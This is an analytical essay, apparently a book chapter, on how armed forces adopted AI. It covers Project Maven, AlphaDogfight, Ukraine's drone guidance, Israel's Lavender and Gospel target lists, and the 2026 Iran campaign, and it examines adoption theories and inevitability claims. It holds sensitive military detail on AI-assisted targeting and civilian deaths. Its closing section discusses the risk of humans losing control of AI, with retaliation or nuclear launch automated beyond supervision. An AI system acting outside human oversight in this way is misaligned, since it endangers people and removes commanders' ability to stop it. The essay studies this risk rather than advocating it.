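On 26 April 2017, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He gave a small team the job of bringing deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, into military operations. His stated reason was that the department had to move much faster to keep its advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". But the team's first task was to sort drone video from the campaign against Islamic State, which had little to do with any rival's AI.

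### Training a detector for drone video

According to Allen (2017) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's video, counting cars and people on a screen and typing the totals into spreadsheets. Outside experts had advised the department to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and in which a mistake would not kill anyone. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, had already won Work over with a demonstration. A start-up had trained a network, for $120,000, to put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven.

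Civilian research had made this possible. In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto, trained on graphics cards, won a photo-labelling contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Such networks apply the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, so what they learn about a truck in one corner also works in the others. By contrast, Murray had needed to show the Mark I each pattern in four positions.

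An object detector has to locate the truck as well as label it. To train one, people draw a box around each object in thousands of pictures and name what is inside. The Department of Defense chose 38 classes of object for Maven, and its labellers had worked through more than 150,000 images by December 2017. Detectors of that period typically proposed many boxes, each with a score for every class, and training reduced an error with two parts:

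*E* = *E*(label) + *λE*(box)

The first part grows when the label is wrong and the second when the box is in the wrong place, and *λ* sets the weight of the second part. In tests, engineers usually accept a box if the area it shares with the correct one is at least half of the total area the two cover. This test is strict for small objects. Suppose a person fills a 10-by-10-pixel square. A box of the right size that is 2 pixels too far to the left shares 80 pixels with the correct one out of a total of 120, so it passes with 67 per cent. If it is 4 pixels too far to the left, it shares 60 out of 140 and fails with 43 per cent.

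The Project Maven team sent its first object-detection software into the field in December 2017, about six months after Congress funded the project. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the software identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60 per cent of the time at first, and about 80 per cent after a little over a week of updates. Engineers had trained it on video from the Middle East, and the new site had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals.

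Manson's account is less flattering. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first site was in Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. The detector judged each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered. If a detector finds a truck in 80 per cent of frames in a 30-frame-per-second video, the box vanishes from six frames every second. The software also marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using it. Maven then sent someone who understood their work to sit with them and adjust the software. They had to decide, for example, whether to mark a person with a box or with a blob, which might hide a weapon. During a live raid the software picked out somebody in the bushes whom no analyst had noticed, but Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong.

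Both accounts could be true, because "correct 80 per cent of the time" may mean that the software found 80 per cent of the objects. If 100 people and vehicles are in view, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 bushes, shadows and animals, then 100 of its 180 marks are wrong. Murray's ship finder had the same problem in 1961. An officer on Maven told Breaking Defense (2018), however, that the project's engineers could retrain their detector on the spot, and did so about six times in the first five days. The software was running at five or six sites by May 2018 and at more than 60 by the end of that year.

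### Google leaves and others take over

Cukor had wanted Google from the start. He got no answer from its DeepMind laboratory and made no progress with its Google Brain research group, but Google Cloud was looking for customers and signed a contract in September 2017. Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter that said "Google should not be in the business of war", and a dozen resigned, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). More than 700 academics also asked the company to pull out. On 1 June, the head of Google Cloud told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but not other military contracts.

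Google's detectors continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped the work. By then Maven had plenty of other suppliers, including Anduril, a defence start-up. Data Center Dynamics reports that Microsoft began work worth $30 million in 2019 and Amazon began work worth $20 million in 2020. The contractor ECS Federal won three more contracts.

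Cukor asked Palantir, a data-analysis company he had relied on in Afghanistan, to build a screen that would show commanders everything at once. Palantir was reluctant to build only a display, but it agreed, and after a contest with other firms its prototype became the Maven Smart System. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, Poulson doubts the common claim that Palantir and Anduril took over from Google, because public records do not show how much Amazon and Microsoft went on to do.

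The protesters changed Google's policy for nearly seven years, but they did not stop Maven. A member of the Maven team later claimed that Google's resistance had delayed the software, and that without the delay ten civilians whom an American drone killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived. Nobody has shown this, and Maven's spread in 2018 suggests that any delay was short. The inevitability claim fits this episode well, because one firm abstained but several others were willing to sell to a rich buyer. Google dropped its promise in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Google now tells staff it "proudly" works with the military, while Anthropic, which refused the Pentagon's latest terms, faces replacement in Maven.

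### AlphaDogfight and the X-62A

Meanwhile, DARPA was testing AI in air combat, a much more prestigious job than counting cars. In the final of its AlphaDogfight trials, on 20 August 2020, a program from the small company Heron Systems flew a simulated F-16 against a human pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's course for weapons instructors. The program won 5 to 0, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Heron had trained it by reinforcement learning. The program flew a huge number of simulated fights and earned points for good positions and hits, and the training adjusted its weights to make the actions that earned points more likely.

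The contest favored the program because the simulation gave it perfect information about both aircraft, which Aviation Today (2020) notes never happens in real combat, while Banger had to track his opponent by eye. The program also took head-on gun shots at close range, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the danger of collision. Fighter pilots today mostly expect to fire missiles from far away, but DARPA had chosen the dogfight largely to win pilots' trust.

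Programs from the same DARPA effort next flew a real aircraft, which responds less predictably than a simulated one. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes their December 2022 flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16. By September 2023 the X-62A was flying mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights, often overnight.

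Officials would not tell Defense News (2024) how often the AI had won. The programme's manager said the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely. The X-36 flights of 1998 had not settled how anyone could trust a controller that learns. The X-62A programme dealt with this by keeping two pilots in the cockpit, ready to take over. That is a good way to test such a controller, but an air force could not use it in a war if it wanted to do without the pilots.

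### Money and reorganisation

In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that whether armed forces take up an innovation depends on their "adoption capacity", which has two parts. The first is money. An innovation's financial intensity, or how much it costs to adopt, depends mainly on the price of the hardware and is lower if the technology also sells to civilians. The second is the ability to reorganise, which matters most when an innovation changes what a force considers its main task or threatens the standing of its leading people, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Young organisations that spend a lot on experiments and define their task broadly find such changes easier.

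| | Little reorganisation | Much reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads fast and widely; the first user's lead is short | Spreads to flexible forces, even poor ones; established powers may lose ground |
| **High cost** | Spreads among rich states, which gain most | Spreads slowly to a few states; the first to master it keeps a long lead |

Aircraft carriers are expensive and disruptive. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018), the Royal Navy invented them in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and first saw carriers as a way to launch spotter planes for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. Even after everyone knew this was the best use, few navies could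 copy it. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. By 2018, China's navy had been working on carriers for two decades and was only starting to operate them well.

Competition gave the Soviet Union strong reasons to want aircraft carriers, as the inevitability claim would predict, but wanting them was not enough. The Soviets instead relied largely on submarines and long-range missiles to threaten American carriers. A state that cannot or would rather not adopt an innovation can sometimes look for a cheaper way to counter it.

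Horowitz had to adapt the theory to AI because in 2018 no armed force had yet used AI to change how it fought. The cost was uncertain because training a large network takes expensive computers, but running the finished network takes much less computing power, and software is easy to copy. If armed forces could use commercial AI, he expected it to spread quickly to many countries, so no country would lead for long. If the decisive programs were purely military, such as ones that coordinate a whole battle, he expected rivals to find them hard to copy, so the first adopter would gain more.

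He expected the reorganisation for Maven to be fairly easy, since no high-status job depended on watching drone video. He thought it would be much harder to replace crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones. The US Navy had already passed over an armed drone based on the X-47B, which could land itself on a carrier, and bought a drone tanker to refuel crewed jets.

Even Maven met more resistance than this suggests. By Manson's account, the team made so little headway with the services at first that it turned to commanders its members already knew. The theory also has a circularity problem, because it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt something until it has tried. Horowitz concedes this problem for arguments about military culture.

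A country that adopts a technology faster can still overtake one that invented it earlier. Suppose country A has a new model six months before country B, but A's forces need five years to reorganise around it and B's need three. B would then be ready a year and a half before A. For armed forces, a six-month pause in building models would matter less than a difference like that in how long they take to reorganise.

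Horowitz still thought governments would feel pressure to compete. If AI spread slowly, they would fear a lasting disadvantage, and if it spread quickly, they would feel they had to race just to keep up. A rival's progress in AI is also harder to measure than its progress in building an aircraft carrier, so each side may assume the worst. But he thought it unlikely that any country could get far enough ahead in AGI to lock in its lead before others caught up.

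### AI compared with electricity

Horowitz thought AI was more like electricity than like a weapon. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe developed the comparison in their 2021 paper *Engines of Power*. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning that it keeps improving, can be applied almost everywhere, and depends on other inventions to be of much use. They argue that such a technology has broad but late military effects, many of them indirect, through a more productive economy. Armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them gain the most.

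The delay comes from the other changes that adoption requires. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about 20 more years to reach half. Owners got the full benefit only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Military uses of electricity also took decades to develop. Practical generators date from about 1870, but radio arrived around 1900 and radar in the 1930s. Electricity also made aluminium cheap, and air forces came to build most of their aircraft from it.

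The telegraph fits this timetable less well. It ran on batteries, and in the mid-nineteenth century Prussia combined it with railways and rifles to project power faster than its neighbours, before generators were of much use. A general-purpose technology can thus have one important military use decades before its broad effects, and Maven may be such a use.

Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, uses the history of earlier general-purpose technologies to argue for putting AI engineers in ordinary units and starting with dull tasks. In one example, four fighters must keep at least two on guard while the others refuel, and their tanker moves without warning. The fuel arithmetic is simple, but a busy crew may settle for a rough guess. A few hundred tools for tasks like this would attract little attention and might add up to a real advantage.

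If the comparison with electricity is right, a state loses little by getting a model some months late but a great deal by having few engineers or weak industry, which makes the race less urgent. The comparison doesn't support giving up AI permanently, because a country that had renounced electricity in 1880 would have been nearly helpless by 1940. AI could also spread faster than electricity did, because it can write much of the software an organisation needs to use it, while people had to redesign factories to use electric motors.

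### The deadline of 2025

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, wanted the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, who had started Maven, was vice-chair. The commissioners wrote in their final report of March 2021 that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade, and that fighting an AI-equipped enemy without AI would invite disaster. They said the armed forces had to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with basic digital skills among the troops and the networks and software to use AI throughout training and operations. They also asked for at least $8 billion a year for military AI research. Several commissioners worked for companies that might sell the results, including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle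 and Google, so their conclusions need support from other evidence.

Horowitz would agree with much of this. He feared that the United States might repeat the Royal Navy's experience, and an organisation that changes slowly needs to start early. The main disagreement is over how much a force suffers if it adopts AI late.

By the commission's standard, American forces were late to adopt AI. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an April 2025 report by Congress's auditors. They found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its plan for linking sensors, weapons and commanders, and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. That May, the Maven Smart System had just over 20,000 users in a department of nearly three million people. Most of the department's people never choose targets, but the commission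 had wanted AI everywhere. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that Maven lacked formal training for its users.

In targeting, though, adoption was quick. During exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. An exercise is easier than a war, but a hundredfold cut in staff still fits Horowitz's definition of a military innovation as a significant change in how a force works. American forces have since used Maven against Iran. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 it ordered that Maven become a permanent programme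 with its own budget line. That order came nine years after Work's memorandum, compared with the 23 years between the first aircraft carrier and the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Probasco thinks Maven grew so fast because it had so little structure, and that it would have grown more slowly as a regular programme. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) similarly describes a team that supervised its contractors well but had not written down its procedures. So the Pentagon got its quickest result by working outside its usual structure, an approach that is hard to repeat across a whole department.

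Missing the deadline did the United States no visible harm. This is weak evidence that the commissioners were wrong about the danger, because no war with China tested its forces. The commissioners were also preparing for a technology that was about to change. ChatGPT came out 20 months after their report, and Palantir did not announce a partnership to bring Anthropic's language models to classified networks until November 2024. The data and networks the commission wanted would have been useful for these models too, but a force that had spent heavily in 2021 on specialised programs for translating and summarising documents would probably have had to replace many of them.

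## 2022 to 2026: what AI did in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

The war in Ukraine was the first large war in which Maven mattered, although the United States was not officially fighting in it. By May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion, the 18th Airborne Corps was using Maven to find Russian equipment and sending the locations to Ukrainian forces, who decided what to fire at. The Americans called these locations "points of interest" to avoid the impression that they had joined the war. According to Kraus, the corps sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. One officer used the words "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe how quickly he approved the software's detections.

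### Drones that finish the flight alone

Ukraine's own forces have used AI mostly on small first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot steers the drone using video from its camera and crashes it, with its explosives, into the target. The video and steering commands travel by radio, so an enemy can jam them with radio noise. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends, when the pilot needs it most. Some units avoid both problems by connecting the drone to the pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which an enemy can't jam. Others use machine vision, software that steers the drone using the camera's video.

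The pilot still finds the target, flies the drone towards it and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers to keep it in the middle of the picture, even if the radio link fails. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* describes one such module, the TFL-1, which takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in less than 20 seconds.

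The Kyiv Independent compares the target locking to focus tracking on an ordinary camera. The module's maker, The Fourth Law, has worked mainly on keeping the lock when a vehicle drives through shadows or a soldier is under trees. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) points out that American weapons have had similar guidance for decades. The difference now is that a module costs about $300 and Ukraine can put it on expendable drones.

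CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that the guidance raises the drones' success rate from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent, and that units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent with each other. If a fraction *p* of drones succeed, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per success on average, which is about eight at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

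But CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, and a drone could count as successful if it came down within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The head of The Fourth Law has claimed a similar improvement, from 20 to 80 per cent, based on preliminary results from one brigade. The gain must also depend on how heavy the jamming is, since guidance helps less where the radio link rarely fails. A large improvement is believable on a heavily jammed front, but it would be a mistake to expect the same figures in another war.

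Few drones had this guidance at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, estimated that the armed forces wanted it on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) expected this to increase killing power twelvefold, but on CSIS's figures the increase would be closer to threefold. If the guided half succeed 75 per cent of the time and the rest 15 per cent, the average rises from about 15 per cent to 45 per cent.

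Guidance did spread, though probably not that fast. Trench Art reports that it came into large-scale use on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In August 2026 Steckler still thought drones under a pilot's full control vastly outnumbered the others. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says the aim is now to put guidance on all frontline drones and that units already use more than 70 AI systems, though this figure counts products, not drones.

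People still choose nearly all the targets. The ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision, and KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) describes Ukraine's military AI as mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person takes part in each decision. Software helps with the search. The ministry reports that one system detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in drone video, taking 2.2 seconds per item. It does not give a rate of false alarms, and false alarms made early Maven tiresome to use.

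In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted that drones with machine vision could not tell targets apart on their own. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that the army had "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and locking on, but no fully independent machines. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. Few of these drones are autonomous weapons, because a person selects the target. Once a drone loses its link to the operator, however, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

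Competition clearly sped up the military adoption of AI. Russia put machine vision on its Lancet-3 attack drones in 2023, and in February 2024 a Ukrainian minister announced that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent. Dual-use technology also helped. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found that more than half of the AI-related components in captured or crashed Russian systems came from companies based in the United States, and that most were ordinary commercial electronics. This evidence fits the inevitability claim well. But war did not bring immediate adoption even in Ukraine, where senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones because they looked crude. Steckler writes that Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overcame the Ukrainian leaders' doubts.

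### Lists of people and buildings in Gaza

In Gaza, Israeli forces used AI to draw up lists of targets. The magazine +972 described the main systems in reports published in November 2023 and April 2024. The Gospel recommended buildings and other structures. Lavender scored people by how closely their data, such as contacts and phone use, resembled that of known militants. Officers chose the score above which a person became a suspect. Lowering it produced a longer list with more mistakes. Another program alerted officers when a suspect had gone home, and they could then authorise a strike on the house.

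Israel's former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said in 2023 that the Gospel had produced 100 targets a day in an earlier war in Gaza, where analysts used to find about 50 a year. In early November 2023 the military said its targeting staff had identified more than 12,000 targets in under a month of fighting. It did not say how many came from software.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) summarises the magazine's findings on Lavender. The system flagged some 37,000 people, officers estimated its error rate at 10 per cent, and reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. If all three figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one reviewer could have gone through the whole list in 206 hours. Officers told the magazine that they used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was a man, which would not catch the mistake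 if the system had flagged a male rescue worker because his phone records resembled a militant's.

The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts must check each target independently. The magazine's account of Lavender rests on six unnamed intelligence officers, so outsiders cannot confirm the numbers. The dispute is partly about words, because a database sorted by score becomes a target list if the people reading it approve almost everything. Records of how long they spent on each entry and how often they rejected one would do much to settle the dispute.

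The same officers said that the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior militant, while the military said that it weighed the expected harm case by case. If the officers are right, a perfectly accurate Lavender would still have led to many civilian deaths, because commanders had decided to accept them and the software let them apply that decision thousands of times.

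### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, which ended with a ceasefire in April. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in the online magazine War on the Rocks, put the operation's total at 13,000 strikes, but the official figure counts targets, and a large target can take several strikes. The official numbers are also rough. The White House counted 10,200 flights for the whole campaign, but Central Command, which ran it, had already reported more than 11,000 after 29 days.

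Kane and Chaudhry also mention 5,000 targets in a single day. The figure appears to be how many targets Maven's users can process, since American forces hit far fewer. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which develops Maven's image-recognition models. According to the official, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Maven also included Claude, Anthropic's language model.

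The actual pace was much slower. The table below uses the running totals in U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), and the White House's final count.

| Period | Targets struck (approximate) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | 5,000 | 420 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 310 |
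| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 220 |

At 5,000 a day, Maven's users could have processed all the campaign's targets in under three days. Something else must have limited the campaign's pace, such as the supply of aircraft and munitions, the time it took to vet each target, or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

Before the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a reprinted Washington Post story. CSIS says Maven's image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user selects it, compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, sends the order, and watches the result on the same screen. Language models let the user ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of earlier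 detections.

People still had to approve the strikes. Legal advisers review each proposed target, and a three-star general or admiral usually signs off on it. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported.

Much of the targeting work predated Maven. American planners had been choosing targets in Iran for decades, the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a target database, and Israeli intelligence supplied many more. In Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, says that 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets, which forces engage in real time. Most of the other 9,000 presumably came from prepared lists. AI should help most with dynamic targets, but there were only about 105 a day on average. By the official's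 figures, that is hardly more than staff could process without AI. Some days were busier, and the official may have been counting a different kind of work, but most of the campaign did not need anything close to Maven's full speed.

CSIS describes the 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. In a Bloomberg story reprinted by Jewish World Review, Cooper called the opening nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq. The United States did not have Maven in 2003, so the system cannot have multiplied the number of targets hit by ten, though it may well have multiplied the speed at which staff process them. Newer stealth fighters, better munitions and good intelligence on Iran could also explain the doubling. Manson told Hendrix that the pace "doesn't have to be because of AI".

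AI probably saved a lot of staff time. If the hundredfold saving in the Army's exercises carried over to war, Central Command could plan a very large first day without an enormous staff. That is a military advantage, but it is not the same as being able to destroy ten times as much.

The speed is also less useful if the targets are wrong. In tests by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry, who report these results, say nobody knows how many of its identifications in Iran were correct.

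On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian state media gave the death toll as at least 175, many of them children, while Kane and Chaudhry put it at 156. The school had once been part of a naval base, but a wall had separated the two since 2015. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reports that a preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators later found that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share data. CNN's sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike,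 report reveals* (2026).

On this evidence, Maven did not misidentify a school as a base. The pace of the campaign could still have contributed to the error. If an analyst needs an hour to recheck one old entry, rechecking 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts an eight-hour day. Software that ranks targets in seconds doesn't shorten the rechecking unless someone has given it the new information.

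The White House called the campaign a victory and claimed it had destroyed more than 85 per cent of Iran's defence industry. But Steckler thinks the faster strikes brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting. He points to Vietnam, where huge bombing totals were a notoriously poor measure of progress.

### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler mainly examines why the American armed forces adopt AI slowly, using autonomous drones as his example. He draws on his experience as an Army aviation officer and on interviews, most of them in October 2025, with Pentagon officials, company executives, a former drone operator, Ukrainian soldiers and others. He sorts the obstacles into eight types and considers which would remain in a war with a power such as China. His method is good for finding obstacles and seeing how they work, but it can't reliably rank them because it doesn't show how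 many months of delay each one causes.

| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | In a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry powerful computers | The hardest might remain |
| Culture | Pilots treated drones as accessories to helicopters | Gives way after early trouble |
| Bureaucracy | Two offices shared the purchase of one drone | Shrinks quickly |
| Politics | Congress kept an old drone that the Air Force wanted to retire | Among the first to go |
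| Industry | Batteries and cheap chips come from China | The worst shortages last |
| Testing | The Fire Scout drone flew in 2013 and got clearance in 2019 | Faster, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | Many drones must share airspace and radio frequencies | Remains hard |
| Human oversight | Permission to fire took up to an hour in Afghanistan | Some delay remains |

Steckler's best example comes from his own experience. In Iraq in 2006, an Army brigade paired Apache helicopters with drones, and its commander said that this raised the success rate of missions from 80 to as much as 95 per cent. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could. Units began leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war. The Army had at first been slow to take drones seriously,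 and it was also slow to admit that the Shadow did not work. It kept the programme until 2025 and even named Steckler's squadron the best aviation battalion of 2021, partly for persevering with the pairing.

The Replicator programme failed because of problems with cost and funding. In 2023 the Pentagon promised several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblade drones at roughly $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Two officials from the programme told Steckler that it had no budget of its own and had to use the armed services' existing contracts.

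Yet the same department can move fast. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS, and American forces were flying it in combat against Iran less than a year later. Its designers had copied the Iranian Shahed. The department could move quickly because the drone was simple and others had already proved the design in war.

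Steckler builds on Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity and reaches a similar conclusion. A major war would remove many of the barriers, but perhaps too late, because new factories, training and doctrine take years. He presents this as a reason to hurry, but it is a reason to hurry with training and reorganisation, which armed forces could do during a pause in building more powerful models.

### Testing rules, budgets and people

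Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 treated rules as the main obstacle, and the board he created can waive many rules on testing, contracts and hiring. Kane and Chaudhry agree that much of this deregulation was overdue. They say the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network still causes serious delay. Approval can take 12 to 18 months, while companies update frontier models every few months.

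They think the larger problem is capacity. The Pentagon has too few machine-learning engineers, and a new one waits most of a year for a security clearance. It often cannot train AI on data from its own operations, because its contracts leave the rights with the supplier. It also has little capacity to test general-purpose models independently, and it has been cutting that capacity. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a large reduction in the office that tests weapons. Steckler reports that its staff was cut by nearly 74 per cent, while Kane and Chaudhry report a cut of about half.

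After these changes, the department still missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its lead AI projects. This is only weak evidence that testing rules were not the main obstacle to adoption, since six months is a short time for a reform to work. A better argument is that people use equipment they trust, and testing is one way to earn that trust. In 2024, while the Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, a warship captain delayed installing an AI update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat. Such caution is reasonable, given that in 2003 Patriot missile batteries running largely on automatic shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew.

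Ukraine has cut its approval time for drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That makes sense for a cheap drone with a pilot, but much less for a system that ranks targets for a whole campaign, where a mistake may go unnoticed until a missile has landed.

In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI office, which had reported to the top of the department, into the research branch. Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that this would make AI look like an experiment and leave it to the normal, slow budget process. They added that safeguards such as human oversight were not the problem. Plumb had run that office, so she was not neutral. Despite the demotion, the Pentagon put the office in charge of Maven the following March. But that decision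 also gave Maven a permanent budget line, which is the kind of step Plumb and Horowitz had wanted.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at two tasks outside targeting, the resupply of ammunition to artillery units and the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. It found that the main obstacle in both was getting the data, much of which was in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that each unit had designed for itself. The planners who used DART in the Gulf War did not have this problem, and a waiver would not solve it. For large software systems, missing data and a lack of trained people seem to be bigger obstacles than testing.

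### A slow spread and a sudden jump in pace

Drone guidance improved gradually. The distance at which Ukrainian software recognises a target grew from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, according to the CSIS study. Guidance reached short-range drones a year before longer-range ones. The change was large for crews under heavy jamming, but it came from cheaper versions of an existing idea.

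The change was sharper for targeting staff. Many were reluctant to use Maven in its first five years, but its use grew quickly after the invasion of Ukraine. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 users by 2026, up from 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS assumes that the number kept doubling every six months, as Palantir says it has. Steady doubling looks sudden once the number of users is large. A system that starts with 1,000 users and doubles every six months has 4,000 after one year and 64,000 after three.

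So far, militaries have adopted AI gradually, and then it sharply sped up a single task, processing targets. The rest of the campaign in Iran would have been familiar to a planner from 2003, with bombers, cruise missiles and a senior officer's approval. Ukraine has a stronger reason than any other country to replace its drone pilots with software, because it is short of soldiers and its enemy jams its radios, yet it trained more than 50,000 new drone pilots in 2025.

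## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over whether AI is a new kind of military threat

AI has so far mostly sped up work that armed forces already did. People can accept this and still expect AI to threaten states soon in ways that no earlier weapon did. This matters to the claim that competition makes powerful AI inevitable, because a state can probably wait a few years for AI if it expects only better targeting, but not if it expects a rival to use AI to disarm it overnight.

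In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing to develop AI exposes a country to three dangers: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI. They consider the first two familiar from past arms races and only the third new.

### The case for novelty

Software can act faster than people can supervise it. If two navies each let software respond to the other's moves, and each response takes ten seconds, the two systems will make 30 moves in the five minutes an officer might need to work out what is happening. Some of those moves may be attacks. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that automatically fire at incoming missiles, but those guns only protect the ship. The danger is greater if software also controls retaliation. Rendall and colleagues think that a race could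 lead states to automate even nuclear launches, and that this might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, which could send launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership, is a partial precedent.

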